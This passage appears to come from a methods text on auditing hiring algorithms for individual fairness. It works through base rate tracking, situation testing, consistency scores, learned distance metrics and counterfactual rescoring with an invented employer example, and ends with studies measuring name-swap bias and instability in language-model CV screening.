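Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, concludes that there is no principled way to choose a metric of similarity between individuals. One option is to use a second algorithm to find the features that best predict the outcome and base the metric on those. But that algorithm might also be unfair, and checking it would require choosing another metric. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features and so give different metrics. Eva considers letting the person concerned choose among them, but a biased decision would then count as fair if the person chose a metric that didn't capture the bias.

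Eva's alternative applies the idea of similar treatment to groups. Base rate tracking requires the difference between the groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates, where a base rate is the share of a group that really has the predicted characteristic:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

The hiring example includes two possibilities for who would do the job well. If 50 people in A and 30 in B would do it well, the base rates differ by 0.20. The classifier then meets the criterion, applied here to pass rates instead of scores, because the pass rates also differ by 0.20. If 50 people in each group would do the job well, the base rates are equal and the classifier fails the criterion.

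Base rate tracking avoids the need for a similarity metric, but it requires true outcomes, which the employer doesn't have for the people it rejected. It also can't settle an individual complaint. Eva concedes that swapping the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group leaves the group's average score unchanged. Even if Dana would do the job well, base rate tracking gives the same result whether the employer passes Dana and rejects Erin or does the reverse.

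Eva replies that other group measures, such as error rates, would reveal the problem if an employer made many such swaps. Her reply is reasonable for judging a classifier as a whole, but one swap among 200 applicants would hardly affect any group measure. Eva also demands a general procedure that yields the right metric for every task, which seems too strict for an audit. Dana's auditor needs a defensible metric for one job, and the employer can openly challenge its weights.

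### Factors chosen by law and context

If choosing features is partly a moral and legal decision, it makes sense to involve people with the authority to make it. In *AI Fairness Compliance*, Calegari (2025) proposes a way to do this based on contextual equality, the idea in European Union law that a court should assess possible discrimination case by case, in light of the relevant circumstances. The assessor starts with an ordinary fairness measure and works with legal experts and stakeholders to identify factors the comparison should account for. As with conditional demographic parity, the assessor then calculates the measure separately for people who share the same value of a factor, takes a weighted average, and compares the groups.

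Calegari's main example is demographic disparity, a group's share of the rejected applicants minus its share of the accepted ones. In the hiring example, B has 70 of the 120 rejections and 30 of the 80 passes, so its disparity is 0.583 − 0.375, or about 0.21. Adjusting for gap status reduces the disparity to 0, consistent with the conditional parity in the earlier split.

The choice of factor had large effects on real data too. Calegari trained models to predict school results, applied 400 thresholds to the predictions, and counted how many of the resulting classifiers had a disparity below 20 percentage points. For 649 Portuguese students, 15% of the classifiers met this standard between boys and girls before any adjustment. Adjusting for weekly study time raised the figure to 51%, but adjusting for the mother's education lowered it to zero. In data from the Canary Islands, where the groups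 were students of higher and lower socio-economic status, adjusting for the mother's education raised the figure from 84% to 91%.

These results show why an assessor should choose the factors for legal and social reasons before calculating anything. Otherwise, someone who wanted a particular verdict could look for a factor that produces it. The procedure still yields a group measure, not a distance between two people, but an auditor can use the agreed list of factors to decide which features belong in a metric. If the list includes experience and the test result but not the gap, then Dana and Frank are at distance zero, and the difference in their results is too large under any tolerance.

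## Comparing a decision with those of similar people

Once the auditor has chosen to compare applicants on experience and test results, Dana's case can rest on a comparison with Frank, who has the same record and passed. But many applicants have no exact match in the other group, and a single pair might be a fluke. Situation testing compares a person with several similar people from each group.

### From paired testers to past records

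The method comes from the social sciences. Researchers send two people who are nearly identical except for one protected attribute to apply for, say, the same kind of loan, and see whether the lender treats them differently. This gives a close comparison, but because the applicants are testers, it doesn't show whether the lender wronged a particular customer.

In 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted the idea to records of past decisions. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, describes their procedure, which has four steps:

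1. Pick a complainant, meaning a member of the disadvantaged group who got the unfavourable decision.
2. Find the k people in each group who are most similar to the complainant, using only features that may legitimately affect the decision.
3. Calculate the share of unfavourable decisions among the k neighbours in each group.
4. Subtract one share from the other, and flag the complainant if the difference exceeds a tolerance t.

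For a complainant from B, the difference is

share rejected among the k neighbours in B − share rejected among the k neighbours in A

*Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) points out that the complainant's own rejection does not count towards B's share. If it did, every complainant would start with one rejection supporting their complaint. A variant, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), estimates what the complainant would have been like in the other group and forms the comparison group from people similar to that estimate.

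Luong and colleagues measure similarity by adding up the differences on each legitimate feature, giving every feature equal weight. Suppose one year of experience and one test point each count as a distance of 1, and Dana's four nearest neighbours in each group are as follows.

| Group | Years of experience | Test result | Employment gap | Distance from Dana | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
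| A (Frank) | 8 | 8 | no | 0 | 64 | accepted |
| A | 8 | 7 | no | 1 | 61 | accepted |
| A | 7 | 8 | yes | 1 | 51 | rejected |
| A | 7 | 9 | no | 2 | 62 | accepted |
| B | 8 | 8 | yes | 0 | 56 | rejected |
| B | 8 | 7 | yes | 1 | 53 | rejected |
| B | 9 | 8 | no | 1 | 69 | accepted |
| B | 7 | 9 | yes | 2 | 54 | rejected |

The employer rejected one of the four in A and three of the four in B, so the difference in rejection rates is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. If the tolerance were 0.20, the auditor would flag Dana's case.

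In Erin's case, by contrast, nobody within a distance of 2 from her record can reach 60 points, even without a gap. If all her nearest neighbours are within that distance, the employer rejected every one of them and the difference is 0.

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) classes situation testing as a measure of direct discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate treatment in US law. Dana's result doesn't fit that label, because all four rejected neighbours have a gap, none of the accepted ones do, and the applicant from A with a gap was rejected like the others. The test detected the effect of a proxy, which it could do only because the auditor had left the gap out of the metric.

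### How far to trust eight people

Chance partly determined who applied, even though the employer's rule involves no chance. If group made no difference and we shuffled the four rejections at random among the eight neighbours, group A would get at most one of them in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24%. A difference of 0.50 or more against B would therefore not be unusual, and on its own it is weak evidence that group mattered.

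The result also depends on k.

| k | Rejected in A | Rejected in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 of 2 | 1 or 2 of 2 | anywhere from 0 to 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 |

The range at k = 2 comes from ties. Each group has two people at distance 1 from Dana, one accepted and one rejected, and the software must leave one of them out. How it breaks the ties may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of rows in a file. Dana has either no case or the strongest possible one, depending on who is left out.

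### Consistency scores

Fairness toolkits often include another neighbour-based measure, the consistency score, which Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013. It describes a whole classifier with one number. In the form that *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives, it is

consistency = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |d_i − average decision among i's k nearest neighbours|

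where n is the number of people and d_i is person i's decision. A score of 1 means that everybody got the same decision as all their neighbours. According to *EARN Fairness* (2024), IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 uses the five nearest neighbours.

Unlike situation testing, this measure takes the nearest neighbours from any group. Žliobaitė gives a mortgage example of why this can be a problem. Suppose all the white residents of a city live in one neighbourhood and all the non-white residents live in another, and a bank approves everyone in the first and rejects everyone in the second based on location alone. Each person's nearest neighbours live in the same area and got the same decision, so consistency is perfect unless k is very large, even though the difference in approval rates between the two groups is as large as it can be.

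Consistency would also be perfect if the invented employer rejected everyone with a gap and passed everyone else, as long as the neighbour search matched people on gaps.

Situation testing flags the bank because it has to find neighbours in the other group. A rejected resident's nearest white neighbours all got loans, so the difference is 1. But those neighbours live in a different part of the city, so the bank can reply that they weren't similar to the resident.

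Consistency also doesn't distinguish people who lost out from people who benefited. Half of Dana's eight neighbours passed, so with k = 8 her own term is 1 − |0 − 0.5| = 0.5. If Frank's eight nearest neighbours are Dana and the other seven people in the table, three of the eight passed, and his term is 1 − |1 − 0.375| = 0.375. Frank, who passed, therefore lowers the score more than Dana, who didn't. *FairSight* (Ahn and Lin, 2019), a tool for auditing rankings, adds a second measure that shows whether the difference from similar people helps or harms the person, and also reports averages by group.

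As with the fairness graph, averaging can hide individual cases in the consistency score. If one isolated applicant out of 200 got the opposite decision to all of her neighbours, the score would fall by only 0.005. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses consistency for its simplicity but cites a warning from Waller and colleagues about this problem and about the score's sensitivity to the metric.

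Two toolkits may not calculate the same thing. *iFair* (2018) corrects what it calls a minor bug in the original formula by comparing each person with each neighbour separately, instead of with the neighbours' average. This gives the same result as the formula above for yes-or-no decisions, but can give a very different one for scores. For example, someone with a score of 0.5 whose two neighbours have 0.2 and 0.8 matches their average but differs from each of them by 0.3.

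The choice of k matters here too. In one set of results in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), the average consistency of the same classifier falls from 0.88 with 5 neighbours to 0.85 with 10 and 0.83 with 15. Training the classifier to treat neighbours more alike reduced the paper's own measure of unfairness, which uses predicted probabilities, by 18%, but hardly changed the consistency of the final decisions. An auditor who looked only at consistency would have missed most of this improvement, and would presumably also miss a similar deterioration.

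### Learning the distance from past decisions

Equal weights are a weakness of the procedure that Luong and colleagues proposed, because irrelevant features can push out the neighbours who matter. In 2021 Lenders and Calders suggested learning the weights from the decisions themselves. Their distance is a weighted version of the ordinary straight-line distance:

dist(x, y)² = Σ w_i × (x_i − y_i)²

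The algorithm picks weights that put people with the same decision close together and people with different decisions far apart. It compares people only within each group, and a penalty keeps unnecessary weights near zero.

Comparing people within groups is meant to deal with proxies. Height, for example, might be correlated with pay only because men are taller and employers pay men more. Lenders proves that a feature gets zero weight in the ideal solution if it doesn't help predict the decision once we know the person's group.

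This wouldn't remove the employment gap in Dana's case. The gap predicts decisions within each group because the employer deducts points for it, so the algorithm would give it a positive weight and choose neighbours who also have gaps. Those neighbours would have lost points too, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the deduction that Dana is complaining about. An auditor who thinks gaps shouldn't count has to remove them from the metric by hand.

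Lenders tested the method on simulated wage data, where she knew which women had been wronged because she had changed their wages herself. The learned distance performed better than earlier ones, especially when the data contained several irrelevant features. She also looked at individual cases in Adult, a data set about income. Capital gain is highly informative about income, and one person had a gain of 5,455 dollars. The ten neighbours chosen with equal weights had an average gain of 1,956 dollars, while the ten chosen with learned weights averaged 5,092. However, all ten equal-weight neighbours shared the person's marital status, compared with three of the learned-weight neighbours. Nobody knows who in this data set suffered discrimination, so these examples show what kind of neighbours each distance finds but not which verdicts are right.

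Lenders and Calders also dropped the neighbours from the disadvantaged group. Their score is the share of favourable decisions among the k nearest members of the advantaged group, which is 0.75 for Dana. They argue that this is closer to the original idea of comparing one person with similar people from the other group. Lenders acknowledges that the score can be high even when an employer treats both groups the same. If 80% of equally capable men and women get a job offer, every woman who was turned down gets a high score.

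To limit such false alarms, they calculate the same score for rejected members of the advantaged group and set the tolerance at the top of the normal range for those scores. They choose k by testing whether 10, 20, 30 or 40 neighbours best predict the decisions made about the advantaged group. Both choices assume that those decisions were fair.

### Adding a distance limit and a significance test

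Iritie and Lenders (2024), in *From Laws to Algorithms*, reject that assumption, since some members of the advantaged group may have received better decisions than they deserved. They also object to a fixed k, because the k nearest people may still be far away. Their version counts everyone within a maximum distance m. To set m, they find each person's distance to their nearest neighbour and take the largest value that isn't an outlier by the usual box-plot rule.

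They bring back the neighbours from the disadvantaged group and calculate

pass rate among neighbours in A − pass rate among neighbours in B

For a rejected member of B, this difference is a discrimination score. For an accepted member of A, the same subtraction gives a favouritism score. A negative result means the neighbours in A did worse, which Iritie and Lenders call reverse unfairness.

Suppose m is 2, and nobody else is within that distance of Dana and Frank. Dana's score is still 0.50. Frank has three neighbours in A, two of whom passed, and five in B including Dana, one of whom passed, so his favouritism score is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47. This score doesn't mean Frank should have failed. His score and Dana's come from nearly the same people, and Iritie and Lenders note that changing one decision in such a pair is likely to reduce the other person's score too.

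Their distance also handles different types of data. For unordered categories such as occupation, it counts any mismatch as 1. For numbers and ordered categories, it divides the difference by the feature's range in the data. The method then squares and weights the results as before.

A person gets a score only if it is statistically significant at the 5% level. The usual test for comparing two proportions requires at least five passes and five rejections among the neighbours in each group. Dana's neighbours include only one rejection in A and one pass in B. At the same rates, she would need 20 neighbours in each group to meet the requirement.

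If the condition fails, Iritie and Lenders use a weaker test, which treats the score as a single proportion and checks whether it is above zero. This test seems too generous. Suppose five of a complainant's ten neighbours in A passed, and her only neighbour in B failed. The score is 0.50, with a lower limit of about 0.24, so the result counts as significant even though the pass rate for B comes from one person.

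They tried the method on the COMPAS data, with Black defendants as the disadvantaged group and a low risk score as the favourable decision. The method gave a score to only about 12% of the eligible people. About 17% had no near neighbours, 44% didn't meet the conditions for a test, and 27% had a result that wasn't significant. The method's scores averaged 0.31, which is higher than the overall difference of 0.24 between the two groups' rates of low risk scores. But the comparison is misleading, because leaving out results that aren't significant pushes the average up.

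The method flagged 221 Black defendants, while the older rule flagged none. The older rule could not have flagged anyone, because its procedure set the tolerance at about 1.12 and a share of favourable decisions can't exceed 1. The difference in counts therefore doesn't show that the method is more sensitive. Without knowing who was wronged, we also can't tell how many of the 221 flags are correct.

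Another problem is that the study matched defendants partly on information that nobody had when the software scored them. The two features with the most weight were whether someone had reoffended and how serious the charge was. Iritie and Lenders treat these as criminal history, but in the public COMPAS files these columns describe offences after the risk assessment. An auditor should check the date of every feature before using it to find neighbours.

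The distance limit protects against bad comparisons, but it also prevents the method from scoring people where the groups are furthest apart. In Žliobaitė's segregated city, no rejected resident has a white neighbour nearby, so nobody would get a score. Iritie and Lenders accept that such people need other kinds of evidence.

### When small errors change the neighbours

Even a good metric gives unreliable results if tiny errors in the data change who counts as a neighbour. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies this problem for audits that compare each person with their k nearest neighbours and combine the comparisons, for example by averaging. The paper holds the classifier's decisions fixed, so any change in the audit's result comes from a change of neighbours.

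What matters most is the separation margin, γ, which is the distance to the nearest person outside the neighbourhood minus the distance to the farthest person inside it. Suppose an error can move each person's record by at most ε. The distance between two people can then change by up to 2ε, because both records may move. In the worst case the farthest neighbour moves away by 2ε while the nearest outsider comes closer by 2ε, so the margin shrinks by 4ε. Maity proves that the neighbours stay the same whenever

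γ > 4ε

and that no smaller multiple of ε would be enough in general.

Dana's farthest neighbour in A is at distance 2. If the next person in A is at distance 3, the margin is 1, and the guarantee covers errors of less than 0.25, or three months of experience. If the employer rounds experience to whole years, the records can be wrong by up to six months, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the next person is also at distance 2, the margin is 0 and there is no guarantee. Situation testing uses a separate neighbourhood in each group, so the margin must be large enough in both groups.

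When neighbours do change, Maity limits the effect on the result. For an average over k neighbours,

change in the audit score ≤ (M / k) × |R|

M is the largest possible size of a single comparison, which is 1 for consistency. |R| counts the people who left the neighbourhood plus those who joined, so replacing one neighbour gives |R| = 2 and a limit of 2/k. This is looser than necessary for consistency, since one replacement can change an average of numbers between 0 and 1 by at most 1/k. For Dana, with k = 4, one replacement can still change the rejection rate in a group by 0.25.

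Maity then measured how much audits change in practice, using logistic regression classifiers on three public data sets. The audit averaged consistency over 10 neighbours. In the harshest test, random errors moved each record by up to 0.2, with numerical features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The volatility in the table is the average change in a person's audit score over 30 rounds of such errors.

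| Data set | Neighbourhoods unchanged | Average \|R\| | Volatility | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 76.5% | 0.52 | 0.0024 | 0.052 |
| Bank (marketing) | 70.5% | 0.63 | 0.0015 | 0.063 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 51.5% | 2.20 | 0.0043 | 0.220 |

Almost half of the COMPAS neighbourhoods changed, but the scores barely did, probably because most new neighbours had the same prediction as the people they replaced. Scores may be less stable for someone like Dana, who is close to the cut-off, where neighbours often have opposite decisions. An average volatility of 0.004 could hide large changes for a few such people. Maity also didn't evaluate situation testing, and real errors in a record can change the person's decision as well as who their neighbours are.

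The experiments also compared four ways of combining the neighbours. The median and an average without the most extreme 20% gave more stable results than using only the worst comparison, with the ordinary average in between. Maity considers this consistent with the theory, but the formula gives the ordinary average the tightest limit. The limits describe the worst case, so they needn't predict the order in practice. A median is stable partly because it ignores a minority of neighbours, but those neighbours may be the evidence in a discrimination complaint.

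### Checks before reporting a result

The auditor should fix k, the number of neighbours, and the rule for ties in advance, and show the results for a few other values of k. A larger k reduces the influence of chance but brings in less similar people. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) uses k = 32 in its nearest-neighbour comparison. In the hiring example, that would include almost a third of each group, many of them people whose records are very different from Dana's.

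**Scaling.** The units of a feature can change who counts as a neighbour. If the employer records experience in months, an applicant with 7 years and a test result of 8 is at distance 12 from Dana, while someone with 8 years and a test result of 1 is at distance 7 and so appears more similar to her. Dividing each feature by its range avoids this, but one unusual applicant can then change the distances between everyone else. If experience ranged from 0 to 20 years and someone with 40 applies, every difference in experience counts half as much as before.

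The more features an auditor uses, the harder it is to find people who are similar on all of them. One Black defendant in the COMPAS data was 45 years old with 38 prior crimes, and the nearest white defendant was 56 with 17 prior crimes. An auditor should therefore report the distances to the neighbours and read their records. Lenders likewise treats a flag as a reason for a human auditor to decide whether the neighbours are similar enough, not as a finding of discrimination.

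**Multiple testing.** If Dana complains, the auditor runs one test. If the auditor instead finds Dana by screening all 70 rejected members of B, some of the flags will be due to chance. Suppose everyone near these applicants had a 50% chance of rejection, whatever their group. With k = 4, a difference of at least 0.50 against B would still appear about 14% of the time, or for around 10 of the 70.

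A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.07% here. With four neighbours in each group, no result can meet that standard. Even if the employer rejected all four in B and none in A, the probability under random shuffling would be 1 in 70, or 1.4%. The auditor would need at least seven neighbours in each group, and with seven, only the most extreme result would meet the standard.

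## Rescoring a case with protected features and proxies changed

Rescoring compares Dana's record with an altered copy of it, so it doesn't need any neighbours. The result depends instead on which features the auditor changes and what values replace them.

### The procedure

As before, the auditor sorts the features into a merit set and a set P of protected attributes and proxies. The auditor then resets the features in P to a baseline, rescores the case, and records the counterfactual shift (the actual score minus the new one) and whether the decision changed. For the invented employer, P contains the employment gap, and the baseline is a CV without one.

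| Applicant | Actual score | Score at the baseline | Shift | Decision flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 56 | 64 | −8 | yes, from fail to pass |
| Erin | 38 | 46 | −8 | no |
| Frank | 64 | 64 | 0 | no |

All 80 applicants with a gap have a shift of −8, but the decision flips only for the 11 who scored at least 52 and less than 60. Three are in A and eight are in B. These 11 are the same people who passed when the employer dropped the deduction in the earlier example.

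Gaps appear on 20% of A's CVs and 60% of B's, so the gap deduction lowers the mean score by 1.6 points in A and 4.8 in B. This adds 3.2 points to the difference between the groups' mean scores. The effect on acceptance rates depends on how many people are just below the threshold. Here, removing the deduction reduces the difference in acceptance rates from 0.20 to 0.15.

An auditor could instead use the average applicant as the baseline. Since 40% of all applicants have a gap, the average deduction is also 3.2 points. Dana's altered score would be 60.8, so she would still flip. But someone with 61 points and no gap would drop to 57.8 and also count as a flip, even though they never received the deduction. Barach rejects an average baseline for this reason and uses the advantaged group's value for every feature in P, so a person who already has those values has a shift of 0. The difference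 between the two groups' mean shifts is 3.2 points with either baseline, because changing the baseline moves both means by the same amount.

A fixed threshold keeps the procedure simple. If the employer took the 80 best applicants instead, the auditor would also have to decide whether to rescore only Dana or everyone. Without the deduction, 91 people have at least 60 points, so 11 of them would still be rejected.

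### A test on income and reoffending data

Barach tested the procedure on classifiers he had trained himself, because he had no access to a commercial hiring system. One used Adult, an income data set, with an income above 50,000 dollars as the favourable outcome. P contained sex, race and whether the person was 40 or older, while education, weekly hours and type of employment counted as merit. The other used the COMPAS data, with a low predicted risk as the favourable outcome. For this classifier, P contained only race, and merit included age, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

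Both classifiers were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Records tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Favourable decisions | 12.8% | 60.5% |
| Decision flips | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Harmed decisions (fail, but would pass at the baseline) | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.078 for sex, 0.386 for race | 0.645 for race |
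| Ratio after correcting every flip | 0.449 for sex, 0.582 for race | 0.703 for race |

He then measured how well different signals pick out the flipped decisions, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped decision ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Adult, the size of the shift had an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.883 for closeness to the threshold and 0.672 for membership in a disadvantaged group.

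An earlier version of the work used a signal that did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.265. It measured the share of a person's score that came from protected features, counting positive and negative contributions alike. For example, Dana's experience and test result contribute 64 points and her gap contributes 8, so the gap's share is 8/72, or 11%. Erin's gap also contributes 8 points, but her other features contribute only 46, so its share is 15%. The signal therefore ranks Erin above Dana, even though only Dana's decision flips. People with weak records tend to have high shares, and they are also the least likely to be near the threshold.

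Barach also found that human review of the 5% of Adult decisions with the largest shifts caught 55% of the harmed decisions, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership or at random.

### What the test results show

The high AUC partly results from the test's design. The ground truth is the method's own decision flip, which depends on the actual score, the baseline score and the threshold, and the signal being tested is the difference between the same two scores. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that the flagged people were wronged by any independent standard.

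An auditor who has calculated both scores and knows the threshold can list every harmed decision directly, without the ranking. On Adult that list would contain about 130 people, or 0.9% of the records, and would include all of the harmed decisions rather than 55% of them. Ranking by the size of the shift finds half of the harmed decisions within the first 1% of records, but finding four-fifths takes 34% of the records, and finding nine-tenths takes 54%. One likely reason is that the ranking ignores the sign of the shift, so it mixes people whose protected features helped them with those whose protected features hurt them.

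The shape of the logistic curve also helps the shift predict which decisions flip. The same change in the weighted sum moves the probability most when the probability is near 50%. If the threshold is also 50%, as is usual, people near it automatically have larger shifts. This would explain the AUC of 1.000 on COMPAS, where P contains a single feature. The invented employer's score doesn't use a logistic curve. All 80 people with a gap have a shift of the same size, whether or not their decisions flip, and the AUC is only about 0.82.

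On Adult, the mean shift was +7.49 points for men and −7.95 for women. The men's positive average is surprising because the baseline is supposed to be the advantaged group's value, and resetting a man's sex to male changes nothing. It can come only from race and age, which were reset at the same time. For example, a man of 50 gets a new score as a man under 40. If being 40 or older raised his score, as it plausibly would in data about income, the altered score is lower and the shift is positive.

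Two other figures support this explanation. On COMPAS, where race was the only feature in P, the mean shift for white defendants was 0.00, as the stated baseline requires. On Adult, 8.0% of decisions flipped but only 0.90% harmed the person, so in the other 7.1% or so, the person must have passed but would have failed at the baseline.

So the +7.49 fits the stated baseline only if the audit treated an age group that the classifier favoured as disadvantaged. That seems to conflict with Barach's own rule, which defines the privileged group as the one with the higher rate of favourable outcomes. It also means that none of the 7.49 points measures an advantage from being male.

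In the paper's worked example, a rejected woman scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 at the baseline. The explanation attributes −9.83 points to her sex, −7.16 to an over-40 indicator and −4.52 to race. The men's average is positive, which would be very unlikely if being over 40 lowered scores. The classifiers measured each feature relative to its average, so the −7.16 may mean that she was under 40 and did not get the points added for being over 40. It would then be wrong to attribute her lower score to being over 40. The three figures also add up to only −21.5, although the shift is −38.1, because the explanation relies on a linear approximation of the classifier.

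The mean shifts don't measure the whole disparity between groups. On Adult, the shifts for men and women differ by 15.4 points, and their rates of favourable decisions differ by 17 percentage points. On COMPAS, the shifts differ by only 1.2 points, but the rates differ by 27 percentage points. Most of the COMPAS disparity must therefore come through features in the merit set, such as previous offences.

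This also limits what correction can achieve. Correcting every flip on Adult means giving each person the decision that a white man under 40 with the same education, hours and type of employment would get. Doing so raises the ratio for sex to 0.449, still far below four-fifths. Barach concludes that the remaining disparity comes from merit features that correlate with the protected attributes, and he recommends human review over automatic correction.

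Another reason for caution is that much of the improvement in the ratio would come from turning people down, which the ratios don't show. Correcting every flip would give a favourable decision to 0.9% of people and take one away from about 7.1%, so the share with a favourable decision would fall from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Correcting only the harmed decisions would instead raise the share to 13.7%.

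### Correcting only some of the flips

Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, had already used rescoring to decide which outcomes to change. They observed that an employer can improve its disparate impact ratio by changing the outcomes of almost anyone in the disadvantaged group, and proposed starting with the people whom the classifier treats differently because of their group. With G = A as the advantaged group, their individual bias score for a member of B is

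bias score = s(x, G = A) − s(x, G = B)

This is the counterfactual shift with the opposite sign, and P contains only the group label. The method has three stages:

1. Calculate the bias score for members of the disadvantaged group in a sample of past cases. Mark those with the highest scores, choosing the cut-off so that correcting them brings the disparate impact ratio into the range from 0.8 to 1.25.
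2. Train a second classifier, the bias detector, to predict from a person's other features whether they would be marked.
3. When the detector flags a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, give them the decision they would have received with the advantaged group's label. Leave everyone else's decision unchanged.

Lohia and colleagues argue that the auditor should predict the bias score rather than calculate it, because calculating it takes many extra runs if there are several protected attributes, and a company may have to pay for each run. The cut-off also prevents the employer from making more corrections than the group measure requires.

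They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and a set of German credit records, with two protected attributes in each. For logistic regression classifiers, the detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on marked people and its accuracy on unmarked people, was above 0.85 in all six tests. The correct answers used to measure this accuracy came from the method's own scores, as in the later audit. Correcting the flagged decisions improved the disparate impact ratio and reduced the share of decisions that depended on the label, with little loss of accuracy. An older method, which changes the decisions closest to the threshold, improved the ratio more in five of the six tests, but it sometimes made more decisions depend on the label.

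With this cut-off, someone whose decision flips on rescoring may stay rejected because correcting other people's decisions has already brought the ratio up to 0.8. The employer would then let the rejection stand despite knowing that the person failed because of their group.

The method would change nothing for the invented employer, because the score ignores the group label. Every bias score is therefore 0, and the ratio stays at 0.60. If the employer used the gap in place of the label, it could correct the eight flips in B, which would raise the ratio to 0.76. The three people from A who were rejected because of the same deduction would remain rejected.

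### Features that the auditor misses or misjudges

Leaving a proxy out of P has the same effect as declaring it legitimate. If the auditor counts the gap as merit, Dana's shift is 0 and the auditor finds nothing wrong. As a partial check, the auditor can use Feldman and colleagues' guessing game and try to predict each person's group from the merit set alone. If the predictions are accurate, some of those features are proxies. The test doesn't show whether a proxy is also a fair qualification, as education may be.

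Moving every correlated feature into P would change too much. In the hiring example, experience may be a proxy, but it also matters for the job and has no obvious baseline. Giving everyone A's average experience would stop the employer from distinguishing experienced applicants from beginners.

Changing proxies one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In the earlier example, Erin passes with 61 points if the gap is removed and she gets credit for three lost years of experience. Removing only the gap gives her 46 points and adding only the years gives her 53, so she fails with either change alone.

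The auditor needs a causal model to determine how many years to add. Rescoring can also create an unrealistic record if the hiring software reads both employment dates and a separate field for gaps. If the auditor clears the gap field but leaves the dates unchanged, the record will contradict itself, and the contradiction may affect the score.

When a person complains, the auditor should therefore report the complete altered record along with the shift in score. The employer can then object that a particular change is unrealistic or that one of the changed features measures merit.

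### Changing names on CVs

Employers also use language models to screen CVs. These models take the whole text as input, so there is no fixed list of features to sort and reset. Researchers instead change a name, a stated ethnicity or a line about hobbies and submit the CV again.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models using about 6,000 real US job advertisements. For each model, they created 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

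GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. No later model significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. These figures are differences in average rates. The study also counted the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

| Model | Yes only for the White name | Yes only for the Black name | Pairs with different answers | White rate minus Black rate |
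|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 points |

GPT-oss-120b had almost no gap between the groups, but swapping the name changed its decision in 2,803 pairs, even though it accepted only about 13% of applicants. More than two in five of the White-named applicants it accepted would have been rejected with the Black name, and about as many of those it rejected would have been accepted. Gemma-4-31B had a larger gap between the groups, but the swap changed far fewer of its decisions.

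The counts alone are not enough to call all 2,803 cases racial discrimination, because the model's answer might change just as often when one White name is replaced with another. The study used settings meant to make the answers repeatable, but did not run this comparison.

### Separating a flip from noise

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, show why the comparison matters. They scored 572 CVs in 11 occupations with four models, then added one line to each CV giving a name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin. They also scored the unchanged CVs seven times. The table shows how often someone who belonged in the top five for a job dropped out of the top five.

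| Model | Same CV, run again | After adding the line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, adding a name or group to a CV changed the shortlist less than rerunning the same CV did, whatever the group. For GPT-6 Luna, the added line usually changed the shortlist more than a rerun did, but stating that someone was male or white had about as much effect as stating that they were female or Black. Ul Haq and colleagues found no significant effect of group on these models' average scores, but warn that this much instability could hide one. JEV, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, gave much more stable results, so the researchers could detect small effects. The largest was 0.37 points on a 100-point scale.

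Laya, another model of this kind, gave identical answers whenever the same CV was repeated, but still dropped many people after the line was added, including men and people labelled as white. The extra line itself seems to have caused this. Repeating the same CV is not enough as a control, even for a model without randomness. The auditor also needs to test a neutral change, such as a different name from the same group.

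Rewording a CV can change how a model scores it. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictitious applicants and rewrote their CVs without changing any qualifications. Small open-weight models scored each CV separately. When the researchers compared pairs of applicants before and after the rewriting, the result changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model, counting changes between a tie and a preference as well as full reversals. Larger models may do better, but an auditor who reformats a CV while removing an employment gap could easily mistake the effect of the formatting for discrimination.

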